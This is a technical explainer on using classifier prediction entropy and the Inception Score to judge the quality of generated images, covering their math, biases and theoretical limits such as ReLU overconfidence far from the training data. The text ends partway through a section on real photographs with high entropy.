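# Classifier prediction entropy as a measure of the quality of generated samples

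## What the measure is and how it is computed

A generative model learns from examples, such as photographs or handwritten digits, and then produces new examples of the same kind. Its output is hard to grade because a new picture has no correct answer to compare it with. Classifier prediction entropy avoids this problem and takes little computation. The evaluator runs the generated pictures through an image classifier that already works on real, labelled images, and measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the possible labels. Evaluators usually take a concentration of probability on one label as a sign that the picture shows something clear and recognisable, and a wide spread as a sign that it is blurred or garbled. The model's score is the average entropy over many pictures, and lower is better.

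The method requires no human judges and no knowledge of the generative model's internals. It is one of the two components of the Inception Score, which Barratt and Sharma called the most widely used metric for evaluating image-generating models in *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018).

### Samples, classifiers and entropy

In the standard formulation, real data come from an unknown probability distribution $p_r(x)$, and the generative model encodes a distribution $p_g(x)$ that should be as close to $p_r$ as possible. For some models, one can calculate $p_g$ for any image, so the obvious test is how probable the model makes real images that were not in its training data. This calculation cannot be done for many models, including generative adversarial networks (GANs), which matter most here because most of the early work on this measure concerns them. A GAN consists of a generator network,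 which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator network, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The two train against each other. An evaluator can only draw samples from the finished generator.

An unconditional sample is generated without a requested class or a prompt. If the user had requested a "7", an evaluator could use a classifier to check whether the sample was a 7. An unconditional sample has no intended label, so the evaluator can only examine how the classifier distributes probability across the classes.

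A classifier with $K$ classes turns an image $x$ into $K$ raw scores, or logits, $l_1,\dots,l_K$. The softmax function converts these into probabilities that are all positive and add up to one:

$$p(y=j\mid x)=\frac{e^{l_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{l_k}}$$

On MNIST, a standard dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, $K$ is 10, and a well-formed 7 typically gets a probability near 1 for the class "7". The ten probabilities always add up to one, so the classifier would assign a distribution over the ten digits even to a photograph of a shoe. A fixed classifier has already been trained on real data, and its weights don't change while it scores generated samples.

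Prediction entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are for one sample:

$$H(p(y\mid x))=-\sum_{j=1}^{K}p(y=j\mid x)\,\log_2 p(y=j\mid x)$$

Prediction entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, $\log_2 K$ for $K$ classes, when every class has the same probability. This maximum is 3.32 bits for ten classes and 9.97 bits for a thousand. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. Both units are common in the literature, so a value reported without its base is ambiguous by that factor.

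### The procedure

1. Draw $N$ independent samples from the generative model.
2. Convert each one to the format that the classifier expects: the same image size, colour channels and range of pixel values as in its training data.
3. Run the classifier on each sample and keep the whole vector of probabilities, not just the top label.
4. Compute the prediction entropy of each vector.
5. Average the $N$ entropies. This is the mean prediction entropy.
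6. Compute the standard deviation $s$ of the $N$ entropies and report $s/\sqrt{N}$, the standard error, next to the mean.

Suppose that a digit generator produces three images and that a ten-class classifier gives these outputs:

| Image | Class probabilities | Prediction entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on "3", the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over nine digits | 0.79 bits |
| B | 0.5 on "4" and 0.5 on "9" | 1.00 bit |
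| C | 0.1 on every digit | 3.32 bits |

The mean is 1.70 bits. Image A's entropy is higher than one might expect from a 90% prediction, because the nine small probabilities add 0.65 bits to the 0.14 bits from the top class. The standard deviation is 1.41 bits and the standard error is 0.81 bits, so three images are far too few to estimate the mean precisely.

Karuvally (2018), in *A Study into the similarity in generator and discriminator in GAN architecture*, used the measure in this form to compare two GANs trained on MNIST, an ordinary one and one whose generator and discriminator share a layer. The digit classifier was right on 99.23% of test images. Over 1,000 samples from each source, the mean entropy was 0.006 for real digits, 0.482 for an untrained generator, 0.2080 for the ordinary GAN and 0.2094 for the shared-layer GAN. (Karuvally gives no unit.) Both trained GANs had a standard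 deviation of about 0.31, so the standard error of each mean is roughly 0.01. The two GANs' means differ by only a tenth of the standard error of their difference, so these figures give no reason to prefer either. Because entropy cannot be negative, a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests a skewed distribution, and a histogram, which Karuvally also plotted, is more informative than the mean alone.

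A small standard error can still mislead, because it covers only the variation among samples from one trained model. Wang and Deng (2026), in *Online local learning for generative thermodynamic computing*, studied simulated physical systems that turn thermal noise into digit-like images. They trained with each of two methods from five random seeds and counted each seed pair as one observation, reasoning that multiple samples from one model do not replicate the training. Fifty thousand images from one training run can establish that one network scores lower than another, but not that the method used to train it is better.

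The preprocessing in step 2 can change the result. The images in Wang and Deng's study have positive and negative values centred on zero, unlike the MNIST images used to train their classifier. They therefore stretched each image so that its 2nd and 98th percentiles fell at 0 and 1, and then applied the usual MNIST normalisation. This stretch raises the contrast of faint images before classification, so a different choice could give the same samples a different score. Wang and Deng warn that the interpretation depends on the preprocessing.

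Their study reports the maximum softmax probability, the largest entry in each vector, where others report entropy. *Generative Modeling of Discrete Data Using Geometric Latent Subspaces* (2026) also reports the maximum, using a pretrained classifier on unconditional MNIST samples. The average was 0.831 for a model that compressed the images to 8 coordinates and 0.982 for one with 32. The same classifier averaged 0.991 on real test images. The value for real data is useful in any such table because it is the only natural target for either the maximum probability or the entropy. A higher maximum usually comes with lower entropy, but two predictions with the same maximum can have different entropies. A prediction of 0.5 on each of two digits has an entropy of 1 bit, while 0.5 on one digit with the rest spread evenly over the other nine has 2.58 bits.

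### Where the idea comes from

The usual source for the idea is *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* by Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016). They wanted a substitute for human annotators, whose judgements varied with the task set-up and their motivation, and became harsher after feedback on their mistakes. They reasoned that an image containing a meaningful object should give a class distribution with low entropy. They applied this idea using the Inception network, a classifier trained on ImageNet (1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes), and reported a good correlation with human judgement.

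It is plausible that well-formed samples get lower-entropy predictions, because training on clear, labelled pictures teaches a classifier which features separate the classes. A picture with one well-formed set of these features raises one logit far above the rest, whereas a blurred picture with traces of a dog, a sofa and a loaf of bread raises several at once. This is a heuristic, and the formula contains no term for realism or for how common such an image is among real ones.

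Salimans and colleagues themselves pointed to a predecessor, the categorical GAN or CatGAN of Springenberg (2015), in *Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Learning with Categorical Generative Adversarial Networks*. Springenberg's purpose was to train a classifier with few labels or none. In an ordinary GAN the discriminator only separates real from generated. In a CatGAN it sorts images into $K$ categories, and its training rewards it for being certain about real images, uncertain about generated ones, and even-handed in its use of the categories. The generator $G$ trains for the opposite result on its own images: each should fall clearly into one category, and together they should fill all $K$ equally. With $D$ for the discriminator and $z$ for the random input, its objective is

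$$\min_G\; -H_G\big[p(y\mid D)\big]+\mathbb{E}_z\Big[H\big[p(y\mid G(z),D)\big]\Big]$$

The term on the right is the mean prediction entropy of the generated images. The term on the left is the negative of their marginal entropy, which is the entropy of the class probabilities averaged over all images. Because of the minus sign, minimising the whole expression makes the marginal entropy large. Springenberg related these terms to older work on sorting unlabelled data, including the regularised information maximisation of Krause and colleagues (2010) and the entropy minimisation of Grandvalet and Bengio (2005).

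In a CatGAN, the classifier learns alongside the generator and is trained partly to give high-entropy predictions on generated images. Salimans and colleagues had less success training with such an objective and used it for evaluation instead, with a fixed classifier trained on labels. The labels matter because a classifier trained without them may learn classes that don't match the real ones. In preliminary experiments, Springenberg noticed that the older methods could divide MNIST into ten classes by assigning two or three of them to common noise patterns and merging several real digits. A confident prediction from such a classifier would not be evidence of a good digit.

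Salimans and colleagues never proposed the mean entropy as a score by itself. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) recommended the prediction entropy of each sample as an indicator of its quality, provided that the classifier was trained on the same dataset as the generative model, but it combined the mean entropy with a separate term for class balance. Karuvally proposed the mean entropy as a score by itself, arguing that quality and variety need separate measures because a score that mixes them does not measure image quality alone.

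### The Inception Score

The mixed score is the Inception Score, or IS. It compares the prediction for each image with the average prediction $p(y)=\mathbb{E}_x[p(y\mid x)]$ over all generated images:

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p_j\ln(p_j/q_j)$, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they part. The exponential only makes the values easier to compare. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2017), in *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D_r(x)) Alternative*, give a short derivation that takes the score apart. Writing out the logarithm of the ratio gives

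$$\ln\mathrm{IS}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_j p(j\mid x)\ln p(j\mid x)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_j p(j\mid x)\ln p(j)\Big]$$

The left-hand expectation is the mean prediction entropy with its sign reversed. In the right-hand one, $\ln p(j)$ does not depend on the image, so the averaging touches only $p(j\mid x)$ and turns it into $p(j)$. What remains is

$$\ln\mathrm{IS}=H(p(y))-\mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p(y\mid x))\big]$$

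or, in the usual shorthand, $H(y)-H(y\mid x)$: marginal entropy minus mean prediction entropy. Barratt and Sharma point out that this is the mutual information between image and label, that is, how much the image reduces one's uncertainty about its label. It follows that the score lies between 1 and the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet.

For the three images in the table, the average prediction is 0.333 for "3", 0.204 each for "4" and "9", and 0.037 for each of the other seven digits. Its entropy is 2.696 bits. Subtracting the mean entropy of the three individual predictions, 1.703 bits, leaves 0.993 bits, so the score is $2^{0.993} = 1.99$ out of a possible 10.

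One can also ask what a single image contributes. Its share is $\mathrm{KL}(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y))$, which equals $-H(p(y\mid x))-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\ln p(j)$. Where the marginal is uniform, every $\ln p(j)$ is $-\ln K$ and the share becomes

$$\ln K-H(p(y\mid x))$$

With a uniform marginal, images with lower entropy always contribute more, so images A, B and C would contribute 2.54, 2.32 and 0 bits. But the marginal of this set is not uniform, and the actual contributions are 1.06, 1.30 and 0.62 bits. Image B, which might be a 4 or a 9, contributes more than image A, a clear 3, because "3" already makes up a large part of the average prediction. So when the classes are uneven, the Inception Score and prediction entropy can rank two images differently.

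### Bias in small samples

*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2020) showed that the two halves of the Inception Score behave differently when the number of samples is limited. The entropy of one sample's prediction depends on that sample alone, so the average over $N$ samples is an unbiased estimate of the model's true mean prediction entropy, whether $N$ is 1 or 50,000. Using more samples only reduces the noise in the estimate.

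Marginal entropy is the entropy of an average, and here the order of operations makes trouble. Entropy is a concave function, so random error in the estimated class shares lowers it on balance. For two classes, Chong and Forsyth found that the expected estimate falls short of the truth by about

$$\frac{C}{2N}\cdot\frac{1}{P(1-P)}$$

where $P$ is the true share of one class and $C$ measures how much the predictions vary from sample to sample. The logarithm of the Inception Score inherits the shortfall. The extreme case is easy to check. With a single image, the average prediction is that image's own prediction, the divergence is zero, and the score is exactly 1 however good the image. With three images it cannot exceed 3.

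Using the same $N$ for every model does not remove this shortfall, because its size depends on $C$, which differs between generators. Chong and Forsyth compute the score at several sample sizes, fit a straight line against $1/N$, and take the line's value at $1/N=0$. Salimans and colleagues had already advised using about 50,000 images because part of the score measures diversity. Researchers then commonly split the 50,000 images into ten batches and averaged the batch scores, which lost some of the benefit because each batch had only about five images per ImageNet class. Barratt and Sharma measured the effect of splitting on 50,000 images and got a score of 9.91 for the whole set and an average of 9.81 over twenty batches. Splitting the set into equal batches does not change mean prediction entropy. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) still reports the score, using 10,000 images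 to save computation.

The estimate is unbiased only in the sense that, on average, it equals the entropy of one classifier's predictions on a model's samples, with one kind of preprocessing. Whether that entropy tracks quality is a separate question that depends on what one means by quality.

### What "quality" can mean

Low prediction entropy is supposed to indicate fidelity, which is how much each sample looks like real data. Diversity is how much of the variety of the real data the whole set of samples covers. A generator that produced only one perfect image of a 7 would have high fidelity and a very low mean prediction entropy, but hardly any diversity. The Inception Score includes marginal entropy to catch such cases, though there is disagreement about whether marginal entropy or prediction entropy dominates the score in practice. *PALATE* (2025), which proposes a new evaluation method,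 describes the Inception Score as mainly a measure of diversity with limited ability to assess fidelity.

The main rival score compares generated images with real ones directly. Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which passes a set of real and a set of generated images through the Inception network, takes the mean $M$ and covariance $C$ of the resulting features in each set, and computes

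$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert M_r-M_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C_r+C_g-2(C_rC_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better, and the value responds to losses of fidelity and of diversity alike. It has a finite-sample bias as well, according to Chong and Forsyth, and small samples make it too high.

Novelty means that the samples are not copies of the training data. It can conflict with fidelity, because a copy of a real image looks as real as the original. Barratt and Sharma note that a model that had memorised a suitable part of its training set would get an extremely good Inception Score. The same holds for mean prediction entropy, because a classifier is most certain about its training images. Some quality scores reward copying by construction. The one in *Gaussian Mixture Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Datasets* (2018) depends on the distance, in a classifier's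 internal features, from a generated image to the nearest training image, so an exact copy gets the best possible score. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025), a study of artificial embryo images, warns that memorisation can also make FID deceptively low. It therefore also searched for the closest training image to each of 50 generated ones per model and setting, and treated a similarity above 0.85 as a possible copy. *Generative Modeling of Discrete Data Using Geometric Latent Subspaces* likewise shows its digit samples beside their four nearest training images, a check that does not depend on the classifier's confidence.

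Usefulness is how well the samples serve some purpose, for instance as extra training data. *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (2018) measures it by training the classifier on generated images instead of the usual real ones. The paper repeats a warning from earlier work that good results in one application of a generative model are no evidence of good results in another. Images can be sharp, varied and new and still make poor training data, for example if they leave out the borderline cases, which a classifier would learn most from and which are also the most likely to have high prediction entropy.

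## What theory says entropy can and cannot reveal

### Class probabilities and the density of an image

When a garbled image gets a low-entropy prediction, it is natural to blame the classifier. Some of the trouble would remain even with a perfect one. Suppose that a classifier outputs the exact probability of each class, given the image $x$. Bayes' rule says what that probability is:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')\,p(y')}$$

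Here $p(y)$ is the share of real images in class $y$, and $p(x\mid y)$ is the density of $x$ within that class, or roughly how often real images of the class look like $x$. The denominator sums $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$ over all classes, which gives $p(x)$, the density of $x$ among all real images.

Multiplying every product $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$ by the same number $c$ changes $p(x)$ by the factor $c$, but the class probabilities and their entropy stay the same because $c$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. For example, suppose the products for one image are 0.08 for "4", 0.02 for "9" and zero for the other digits, and those for a second image are ten billion times smaller. The classifier gives both images 80% for "4" and 20% for "9", with an entropy of 0.72 bits, although real data contain images like the first one ten billion times as often. Prediction entropy depends only on the relative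 sizes of the products at $x$, so it carries no information about how probable $x$ is.

The softmax function has the same property, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same amount. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) used this freedom to model $p(x)$. They treated $\log\sum_k e^{l_k}$, which does change when all the logits shift together, as $\log p(x)$ up to a constant, and trained the network to make it fit that role. The extra training was necessary because the usual classifier loss, $-\log p(y\mid x)$ for the correct label, depends only on differences between logits and so doesn't fix their common level.

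Marín (2026) writes in *ZeroPoint* that when a model must choose from a list of options, equally bad options get the same probabilities as equally good ones, and an option only slightly less bad than the rest gets most of the probability. Equally bad options produce a high entropy, but the second case is dangerous for anyone scoring generated images because the entropy is low. Suppose that the logarithm of $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$ is −1000 for nine digits and −993 for the tenth. The image is extremely improbable under all ten, yet the tenth gets a probability of 0.992 and the entropy is 0.09 bits. Spread over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the gap of 7 is less than 0.01 per pixel.

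*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the classifier's training data. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its labels to assign, not whether the input belongs to the training distribution. In the paper's example, a network trained on cats and dogs may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) likewise attributes overconfidence to $p(y\mid x)$ leaving out the domain that $x$ comes from.

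More training data wouldn't help, because it only brings the classifier closer to the exact $p(y\mid x)$, which already has the defect. Bayesian methods, which average the predictions of many plausible settings of the weights, have the same problem. As data accumulate, the plausible settings converge, and in an experiment with three classes Li and colleagues found that such a method got worse at detecting OOD inputs as its training set grew. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that $p(y\mid x)$ is undefined where real data never occur, because its definition divides by $p(x)$, which is zero there. A trained network's output for such an image is an arbitrary result of its architecture and training.

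$p(x)$ would not be an ideal quality score either. A generator that always produced the one image with the highest density would get the best possible average density but would be useless. Grathwohl and colleagues also note that a point in a high-dimensional space can have a high density and still almost never be sampled, if the region around it is small enough. But an image that no real process would produce has a low $p(x)$, and prediction entropy can't detect this.

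### Two overlapping classes

Barratt and Sharma give a one-dimensional example in which one can calculate everything. Real data are single numbers from two equally common classes, with normal distributions $N(-1,2)$ and $N(1,2)$. If 2 is the variance, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

$$\frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2\cdot 2}=x$$

so the perfect classifier is the logistic function, $p(y=1\mid x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Its behaviour on the positive side is as follows, and the negative side mirrors it.

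| $x$ | Probability of the likelier class | Prediction entropy | Density of real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 bit | 0.220 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.84 bits | 0.193 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.53 bits | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.058 bits | 0.0026 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0007 bits | 0.0000000002 |

The classes overlap so much that their combined density peaks at zero, where the classifier is least certain. The most typical value in the real data therefore gets the worst possible entropy. The value 10 gets an almost perfect entropy, though real data fall that far from zero only about once in ten billion draws. The classifier is still correct, because a real 10 would almost certainly belong to the class centred on 1.

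The prediction entropy averages about 0.71 bits over the true distribution. A generator that emits only +10 and −10, half the time each, averages 0.0007 bits and so scores better than the true distribution. Barratt and Sharma made this argument about the Inception Score, which also increases when the classes are balanced. That does not fix the problem, because the ±10 generator is perfectly balanced. It scores 1.999 out of a possible 2, against 1.22 for the true data. The optimal generator emits plus and minus infinity.

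Less extreme generators can also score well. Barratt and Sharma mention a uniform distribution from −100 to 100, which has a mean prediction entropy of 0.024 bits, and a normal distribution $N(0,20)$, which has 0.38 bits, again with 20 as the variance. Both spread their samples too widely, which moves samples away from the boundary between the classes.

### Real data as the target

A perfect generator has $p_g=p_r$, so every average over its samples equals the corresponding average over real data, including the mean prediction entropy. The target is therefore the mean entropy of real data, not zero. If real data average 0.71 bits, a generator that averages 0.0007 bits has missed the target. A difference larger than the sampling error shows that the generator is imperfect, provided that the real and generated images went through the same classifier and preprocessing.

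For MNIST the correction hardly matters, since the prediction entropy of real digits is close to zero (0.006 in Karuvally's measurements). It matters more where real images are ambiguous. Human annotators gave some ImageNet photographs more than one label, typically because several objects were in view. Li and colleagues found that classifiers were markedly more uncertain about these photographs than about other ImageNet images. A generator that reproduces such scenes faithfully should therefore have a higher mean prediction entropy than one that produces a single centred object every time, and treating low entropy as good would wrongly rank the second generator higher.

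The real images in this comparison should be ones the classifier did not train on, or the target will be too low. Barratt and Sharma suggest treating the Inception Score of a held-out validation set as, in some sense, an upper bound on what a generator can achieve. Some generators in their own two-class example score higher than the true data, so the validation score is more useful as a warning threshold than as a strict bound. A generator that scores better than held-out real images has probably lost variety, copied training images, or found images that exaggerate whatever the classifier responds to. Experiments that adjust images to raise the score have deliberately produced such exaggerated images.

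Matching the target is necessary but not sufficient for a generator to be perfect. In the two-class example, a generator that emits only +1.42 and −1.42 matches the true mean entropy of 0.71 bits and the true marginal entropy of 1 bit, but it produces only two values, while the real data are continuous. A generator that emits 0 in 71% of cases and splits the rest equally between +10 and −10 also matches both entropies.

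### Collapse, copies and mixtures

The same failures are easy to construct with images. Suppose a digit classifier's prediction entropy is 0.1 bits for a clear digit, 1.1 bits for a genuine but ambiguous one and 3.1 bits for a garbled one. Suppose also that 88% of real digits are clear and 12% are ambiguous, and that all ten classes are equally common.

| Set of images | Mean prediction entropy | Marginal entropy |
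|---|---|---|
| Real held-out digits | 0.22 bits | 3.32 bits |
| One clear 7, repeated | 0.1 bits | 0.1 bits |
| One clear image per digit, repeated equally often | 0.1 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Exact copies of clear training images | 0.1 bits or less | 3.32 bits |
| 96% clear digits, 4% garbled | 0.22 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Every digit slightly blurred | 0.22 bits | 3.32 bits |

A generator that always outputs the same image of a 7 is the extreme case of mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of output. Mean prediction entropy can't detect this because no term compares one image with another. Marginal entropy can, but it misses a generator that produces just one image of each digit, because the classes are perfectly balanced. That generator would have an Inception Score of 9.3 out of 10, higher than the 8.6 that real digits would get.

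A generator that copies only clear training images even beats the real data, and nothing in the classifier's output gives the copying away.

The generators in the last two rows of the table have the same mean entropy as real digits, but a user could discard the 4% of images that one garbles and keep the rest, whereas the other blurs every image. A histogram of the individual entropies would distinguish these two generators from each other and from real digits. But a generator that copied a representative sample of the training set would roughly reproduce the histogram for real digits. No statistic calculated only from the ten class probabilities can distinguish two images that get the same probabilities, and a very large number of images share any given set of probabilities.

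### Far from the training data

The ±10 generator benefits from a classifier that grows more certain as the input moves away from the data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large class of neural networks behaves this way, so the problem is not limited to this one-dimensional example.

A ReLU network is built from layers that take weighted sums of their inputs and then replace negative results with zero. This replacement is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each unit is either on or off, and while the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the whole network reduces to one affine function, that is, a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. The patterns divide the space of all inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. On region $Q_l$ the vector of logits is

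$$f(x)=V^l x+a^l$$

with one row of the matrix $V^l$ for each class. Convolutional layers, residual connections and the usual pooling operations all fit this description.

The theorem assumes that no $V^l$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$, there is a class $k$ for which

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}p(y=k\mid \alpha x)=1$$

Multiplying $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it away from the origin in a straight line. Along almost every such line, the maximum softmax probability approaches 1, so the prediction entropy approaches zero.

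The proof has two steps. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line that leaves one can't come back to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From that point on, the logit of class $j$ is $\alpha\langle v_j,x\rangle+a_j$, where $v_j$ is the class's row of the matrix and $\langle v_j,x\rangle$ its product with $x$. Every logit is now a straight-line function of $\alpha$, and the class $k$ with the steepest slope wins:

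$$p(y=k\mid\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k}e^{\alpha\langle v_j-v_k,\,x\rangle+a_j-a_k}}$$

Every $\langle v_j-v_k,x\rangle$ is negative, so each exponential shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows. The word "almost" allows for directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope. These directions have zero volume unless the two classes have identical rows, in which case they tie everywhere in the region, which is why the theorem needs its condition. Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it, though they don't say how one might enforce a violation. The logistic classifier in the two-class example is the simplest case, with a single region covering the whole line.

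Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, does not help. It divides all the logits by a constant, which makes the slopes shallower but leaves the limit at 1. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the analysis to inputs in which only one feature grows, and to prediction entropy and other measures of uncertainty. Under a similar mild condition on the weights, the prediction approaches a fixed distribution as that feature grows, so the entropy levels off. The result also holds for averages over several networks.

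It is less clear how much this matters for images, because pixel values are bounded and a generator of ordinary images can't move arbitrarily far along the line. Hein and colleagues say the theorem does not apply directly to images, although in their tests classifiers still made confident predictions on noise images that they had scaled up and then forced back into the permitted range. The result applies more directly to inputs with no natural upper limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026), for example, cites it for a model that takes time as an input.

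Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) argue in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that the theorem encourages a misleading picture of outliers. With one or two input dimensions, scaling up a data point is the most obvious way to create an outlier. With images, the outliers people worry about have ordinary brightness and unfamiliar content, and it is debatable whether a digit with magnified pixel values is an outlier. This seems right for most image generators, but preprocessing is a practical exception. A contrast stretch like the one Wang and Deng applied to their samples enlarges the differences between pixels, which could lower the entropy by the same mechanism without making any shape more digit-like.

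The architecture also affects how confident a network can become. Some networks contain layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network to a standard size for each input. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, note that this keeps the logits bounded, so the probability can't get arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalisation, which the Inception network uses, takes its scale from the training data and doesn't bound the logits. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a related bound for infinitely wide networks that predict a number instead of a class. In their small experiments, networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data indefinitely, and adding a single normalising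 layer made the output level off. A bounded logit can still be large, however. If the winning logit levels off 20 above each of nine others, the winning class has a probability of 0.99999998 and the entropy is practically zero.

Hein and colleagues also proved that a different kind of classifier behaves in the opposite way. A radial-basis network computes each logit from the distances between the input and the training points $x_i$:

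$$f_k(x)=\sum_{i}w_{ki}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}$$

Each training point contributes a bump that fades with distance, and $\gamma$ sets how fast. Far from all of them every logit is close to zero, so every class gets a probability close to $1/K$. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training point and $A$ the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Then every class probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once

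$$r^2\ge\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\!\left(\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}\right)$$

With ten classes, $\gamma=1$, $A=10$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, a distance of 2.16 is enough, and the entropy there exceeds 3.3 bits out of a possible 3.32. For this classifier, high entropy does mean that the image is far from the data. ReLU networks are therefore overconfident because of how they extrapolate, not because of the entropy formula. Hein and colleagues describe getting a comparable guarantee for a class of neural networks as an important open problem.

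One partial remedy is to add a class for "none of these". Rashid and colleagues build its logit from the squares of the network's internal features, so that far from the data it outgrows the other logits, which are linear in those features. They prove that a ReLU network with this addition assigns almost every sufficiently distant input to the extra class. An evaluator using such a classifier would have to check the extra class's probability separately, because when that class takes nearly all the probability, the prediction entropy is again near zero, and entropy alone would rate a very poor image as highly as a very good one.

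### When low entropy would track fidelity

The usual reading of low entropy as a sign of high quality would be sound if the generator's failures were images that blur or mix classes, and if the classifier were uncertain about images unlike its training data.

The second assumption has a precise form. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) treats inputs as a mixture of data that belong to the task and data that don't, and argues that predictions on the latter should be close to uniform. If $w(x)$ is the probability that an input $x$ belongs to the task, the class probabilities become

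$$p(y\mid x)=w(x)\,p(y\mid x,\text{in})+\frac{1-w(x)}{K}$$

Since $w(x)$ depends on the density of real data at $x$, so does the entropy, and the argument from Bayes' rule no longer rules out the usual reading. In the two-class example, suppose 1% of inputs come from a uniform background between −100 and 100. The entropy stays at 0.84 bits at $x=1$ and rises from 0.058 to 0.12 bits at $x=5$. At $x=10$, where the background accounts for practically all the density, it rises from 0.0007 bits to 1 bit, so the ±10 generator now gets the worst possible score. However, an ordinary classifier is not trained with such a background, and there is no guarantee that it behaves as if it had been.

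Pearce and colleagues explain why it often does, at least in part. The last layer of a network computes each logit from a vector of features $z$, and they write the logit as $\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert\cos\theta_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight vector of class $i$ and $\theta_i$ the angle between it and $z$. Training tends to give the classes weight vectors of similar length, spread evenly in different directions, with the features of each class clustered along its own vector. Training also turns the earlier layers into a filter for whatever distinguishes the classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains few of these distinguishing features, which makes $\lVert z\rVert$ small, or contains them in odd combinations, which leaves $z$ pointing along none of the weight vectors. Under idealised assumptions they reduce this to one formula for the maximum softmax probability:

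$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\exp\!\big[-\lVert z\rVert\big(\tfrac{1}{K-1}+\max_i\cos\theta_i\big)\big]}$$

With ten classes, strong features ($\lVert z\rVert=10$) that align well with one class ($\cos\theta=0.95$) give that class a probability of 0.9998. Weaker features ($\lVert z\rVert=4$) with a cosine of 0.5 give it a probability of 0.56, and the entropy is about 2.4 bits.

Researchers tested the idea of a filter on a network trained on digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels. The network classified $2^{27}$ random patterns, more than 100 million, and the ones it was most confident about all contained traces of the predicted digit. This supports the usual reading, since the classifier's confidence did separate digit-like patterns from other noise. But the digit-like patterns were still noise, and a generator that produced them would have scored well.

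A given classifier is not guaranteed to have these properties. In another experiment, Pearce and colleagues fixed the last-layer weights in various arrangements and trained the rest of the network on three classes of digits. Every version classified about 99.5% of the test digits correctly, but the versions differed widely in how well their confidence separated digits from pictures of clothing. Mukhoti and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data can give the same OOD input any entropy from low to high. High test accuracy is therefore no evidence for the second assumption, and an evaluator would have to check it on images known to be bad.

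The first assumption depends on how generators fail. A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 lies near a decision boundary, where any reasonable classifier is uncertain, so entropy should detect this failure even if the classifier extrapolates badly. It should also detect blurring that weakens the features separating the classes. Other faults leave those features intact. A dog with five legs still has a dog's head and fur, and an otherwise perfect 7 with a stray mark in the corner is still plainly a 7. When a network filters out everything except the features that distinguish its classes, its entropy rises on unrecognisable images, but the same filtering tends to remove faults like the fifth leg, so entropy can miss them in recognisable images.

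## How the reading changes with the classifier and the dataset

### Real photographs with high entropy

A mean prediction entropy of 4.7 bits can be good or poor, depending on the classifier and its training images. Barratt and Sharma ran three sets of images through an Inception network trained on ImageNet and calculated the mean prediction entropy of each set.

| Images | Mean prediction entropy | Number of equally likely classes with the same entropy |
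|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation photographs | 1.97 bits | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 training photographs | 4.664 bits | 25 |
| Uniformly random pixels | 6.512 bits | 91 |

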